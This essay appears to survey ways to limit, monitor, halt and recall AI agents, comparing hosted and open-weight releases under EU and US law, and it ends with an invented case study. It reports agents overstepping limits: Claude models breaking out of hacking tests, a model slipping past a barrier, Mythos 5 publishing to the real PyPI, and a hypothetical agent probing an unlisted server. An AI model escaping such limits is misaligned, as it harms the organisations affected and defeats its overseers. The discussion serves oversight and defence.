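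A false lapse can hurt people who depend on the service. If a hospital's scheduling agent stops overnight because a renewal server is down, staff may arrive to find no operating list. An automatic lapse, like the Soviet destruct timer, takes effect without a human decision. An operator can reduce this danger by trying the renewal several times, warning users early and letting a lapsed agent show records without changing them. The drawback is that a faulty agent also keeps some of its access for longer.

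Credentials that expire give no protection if a script renews them all without checking anything. An agent that can reach the system that issues credentials may also be able to renew its own. Each renewal should depend on a check that the agent could fail, such as a person's review of the previous day's activity.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

An operator can keep an agent off the internet, let it read a database but not change it, cap its spending, or require a person to approve every deletion. These limits prevent damage without anyone having to notice a problem in time.

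The evidence for technical barriers comes largely from failures. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the limit on internet access existed only in the models' instructions. A technical barrier would probably have kept the models inside the test, although one of OpenAI's research models later got around such a barrier through a configuration error. An operator therefore needs to attack its own barriers before trusting them, especially if the agent is good at hacking.

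In OpenAI's gpt-oss study, the researchers wanted the model to browse the web while it worked on security puzzles, but not to look up the solutions. They had o3 list websites that carried solutions, repeated this until the list seemed complete, and blocked those sites and any page that contained an answer or a puzzle's name. They saw no cheating with these blocks in place.

That list worked for a fixed set of puzzles whose answers the researchers knew. In real use, nobody can list every site where an agent might do harm. An operator can instead list the sites that the agent may visit and block everything else. This is safer but makes the agent less useful, because an agent that books flights and is limited to three airlines' sites will miss a cheaper fare on a fourth.

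If an agent asks for human approval fifty times a day, the person supervising it will soon approve without reading. It makes sense to reserve approvals for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending money or publishing software.

Once a model's weights are public, each user sets the limits for their own copy. A hospital can keep its copy off the internet, which protects its patients from accidents, but a criminal will connect a copy to whatever systems are useful to them.

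### Monitoring, and someone who can act on it

An agent's own account of its work can be wrong even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone, as when Mythos 5 concluded that the real internet was a simulation. A record of outgoing connections would have shown the model's package going to the real PyPI. The most useful records are those that the agent can't write or edit, such as network traffic, database logs, or complaints from outsiders.

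Somebody then has to act on the record. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a system the Act classes as high-risk be able to understand its limits, spot unexpected behaviour, and override or interrupt it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

Timing matters as much as skill, because overseers can prevent harm only if they can notice a problem, decide what to do and carry out the halt before the harm happens. Sputnik 2's telemetry timer left people on the ground without readings while the cabin was overheating. Anthropic examined its test records months after some of the intrusions, which was too late to stop them, though such reviews can prevent later incidents.

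Too many alarms can also make a monitor ineffective. Suppose a service's agents take a million actions a day and ten are harmful. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags one per cent of harmless ones will raise about 10,000 alarms, of which about ten are real. No team will read them all carefully for long. The operator can reduce the number by having people check only the actions that could do lasting damage. Software can hold those actions until someone has checked them.

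None of this applies to published weights. After publication, the developer can look for modified versions on public websites and listen to victims. It may learn that harm has happened, but it can switch off only its own copy.

### Defences outside the system

A security patch works against every copy of a model, whether hosted, published or stolen, and against human hackers as well. This is a great advantage when nobody can recall the system. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High, and called for more investment in making society resilient to biological and cyber threats.

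The record in computer security is fairly encouraging. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package without anyone having to halt the model, and standard security practice would have prevented most of the AI-assisted attacks that Britain's cyber security centre reported in November 2026.

The gpt-oss study suggests another reason defences help. Its researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker using a private machine to search public code for flaws could make that many attempts. An attacker trying to get into a live network unseen might not be able to, because a defender who watches for failed attempts would have hundreds of chances to notice. This protection weakens as models need fewer attempts.

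Patches protect only the people who install them, and some machines go unpatched for years. Other harms can't be patched at all. No software update stops people from being fooled by an imitated voice, though a bank can call back on a known number before acting on a spoken request. Amodei warned that in biology a defence may take years to develop. Defences outside the system also shift the burden of a release onto people who had no part in it.

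A developer can take on some of that burden by reporting the flaws its model finds and giving defenders access before anyone else. Z.ai gave defenders early access to GLM-5.3. Early access is useful only if it gives defenders enough time to finish repairs, so a developer could wait to release a model until the most serious flaws have patches.

Defenders also need a plan for attacks that succeed, even if the halt works perfectly. They have to know who will disconnect the affected machines, where the clean backups are and whom to warn.

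### Not deploying

A developer can also decide not to release the system. This protects people even if every later safeguard would have failed, and the developer can still release it later.

A company can limit a release instead of refusing it outright. It might host a model but never publish the weights, or sell an agent without the tool that makes it dangerous. OpenAI published gpt-oss but kept back the versions it had trained for biology and hacking. That made misuse harder, but someone with enough skill and money could still start from gpt-oss and repeat the training.

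Refusing to publish a system denies people its benefits, including those who would have used it to defend themselves. A rival may also publish something similar, in which case the refusal protects people for only a few months. A model that a company keeps to itself can still do harm. Thieves can steal it, and the Claude models that broke into real organisations did so during tests, with no customer involved.

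Refusal makes most sense if a modified version could do severe harm, outsiders could not defend themselves in time, and the limits a host could impose would not prevent the harm. If those limits would prevent it, hosting the system may be enough.

### Duties to stop or recall in the European Union

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings them "to a halt in a safe state". Cutting the power may not satisfy this, for example if the system controls a moving machine. The high-risk category covers certain uses listed in Annex III, in fields such as recruitment, education and border control, and AI in products regulated by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

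The requirement was not yet in force in December 2026 because an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), had postponed it in July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The same dates apply to a related duty in the European Commission's *Article 20*, under which a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

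National authorities already have some power to step in. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority that finds a risky AI system in breach of the EU AI Act must order its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days. If the operator does not, the authority can itself restrict or recall the system. This power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. Until the high-risk rules take effect, authorities can use it only to enforce the parts of the act already in force, such as its bans on certain uses.

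The European Commission holds this power over general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission's *Article 93* lets it "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. Before making a request, it may hold talks with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, this power also starts on 2 August 2026.

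It is unclear what recalling published weights would mean. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the recall of an AI system as any measure "aiming to achieve" its return or to take it out of service or disable it. A provider might meet that definition by taking down its download page and asking users to delete their copies, even if the copies kept working. The Commission can order a provider to attempt a recall, but it cannot make a complete recall possible. The definition also covers systems made available to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal purposes, and it refers to systems, although Article 93 applies the word "recall" to models.

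### What American laws require

California came close to adopting a broader shutdown duty in 2024, when its legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024). The bill would have applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The developer would also have had to describe in writing when it would do so, and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

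The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training, the model and all its copies and modified versions "controlled by a developer". The quoted phrase excluded copies run by other people, so a developer that had published its weights could comply fully by switching off its own servers while those copies kept running. If the duty had covered every copy, such a developer could not have met it, and the bill would in effect have banned open releases of the largest models. A legislature that writes a shutdown duty has to choose one of these results, because developers have no technical means of shutting down copies they don't control.

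SB 1047 dealt with open-weight models mainly through a different rule, which applied before release. It barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. The developer's tests had to cover changes that people might make after training. The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

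Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In September 2025 he signed a more modest one, SB 53. It took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following a year later. Developers of the most advanced models must publish reports on their safety testing, and those with revenue of at least $500 million must also write detailed safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, according to MultiState (2025).

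New York's RAISE Act, enacted in December 2025, requires similar frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that New York amended the act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws rely on disclosure. A report filed within 72 hours may help authorities prepare for the next incident, but many agents will have finished their work long before it arrives.

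In September 2026 Newsom returned to the idea of a "kill switch", Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. His executive order asked state agencies for recommendations on emergency shutoffs by 16 November (Mills, 2026, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*). The order did not require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Any shutoff requirement that follows will raise the same difficulty about copies.

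That month senators were also negotiating a draft federal bill that would let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A power to block models before release would apply to open weights at the only point when blocking them could work. The government can already stop some hosted models by other means, as it did with Anthropic's in June under export-control law.

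### One agent, hosted and then proposed for release

Suppose a company develops an agent that maintains software for small businesses. It reads a customer's code, finds security flaws, and writes and installs fixes. The company wants to offer it as a hosted service in January and perhaps publish the weights later, for customers who don't want their code on outside servers. The company and its results are invented.

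Before the launch, the company fine-tunes a copy of the agent to attack networks and finds that it does this well, as expected for an agent designed to find flaws. The company decides to host the agent anyway, because it can filter requests, but spends more on protecting the weights from theft. It also writes down two conditions for publishing the weights, which outside testers will check. The fine-tuned copy must do no better than the best public model modified in the same way, and it must break into a defended test network in no more than ten per cent of attempts.

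During the hosted period, the agent's login to each customer's system lasts an hour. If a renewal fails, the agent restores the last working version of the software and stops. It can reach only the servers the customer has listed, and a person at the customer's office approves each repair before it goes live.

In March the network log shows the agent trying to connect to a supplier's server, whose address it had found in a customer's code. The limit on which servers it can reach blocks the attempts. An on-call engineer sees the alarm, halts the agent within ten minutes and finds the cause. By evening the company has corrected the agent for every customer, without anyone outside the company having to do anything.

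In June the company considers publishing the model. People running it on their own computers could then do without the list of permitted servers, the log and the engineer, all of which were involved in the March incident.

| Measure | While the company hosts the agent | After it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Testing modified versions | A bad result can lead to a withdrawal | A bad result can only lead to a warning |
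| Staged release | The company can go back a stage | It cannot go back |
| Expiry | Logins lapse every hour | Outside services can refuse logins, but copies keep working |
| Limits on reach | The company and customer set them | Whoever runs a copy sets them |
| Monitoring | Network logs and an engineer on call | Reports from users and victims |
| Outside defences | They help if the other measures fail | They are the main protection |
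| Not deploying | The company can end the service | The choice has gone |

The company repeats its attack test. The modified agent gets into the network in 3 of 20 attempts, and the best public model in 1 of 20. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, so the testers run 200 attempts with each. The agent succeeds 31 times and the public model 9 times. The agent fails both conditions, so the company does not publish it.

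Customers who need privacy still have a fair complaint. The company could install the full agent on their own machines under contract, but the weights might then leak from any of those machines. Instead, it trains a smaller model that finds common flaws but can't install anything or run long tasks, and tests an attack version of that too. The smaller model passes, and the company publishes it. In the meantime, it gives the maintainers of widely used software free access to the hosted agent, so they can find and patch flaws before attackers have an equally good tool.

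By December the best public model gets into the test network as often as the company's attack version does. The full agent now meets the first condition, since it would add little to what attackers can already download, but it still fails the second, at about 15 per cent. If the company had set only the first condition, it could now publish, and so could every other developer whose model was no more dangerous than the last one released. The company could reasonably decide that its limit is now too strict, because refusing to publish protects fewer people. But the release of another dangerous model would not be enough to justify accepting 15 per cent. The company would need to point to some other change, such as better defences in the businesses attackers would target.
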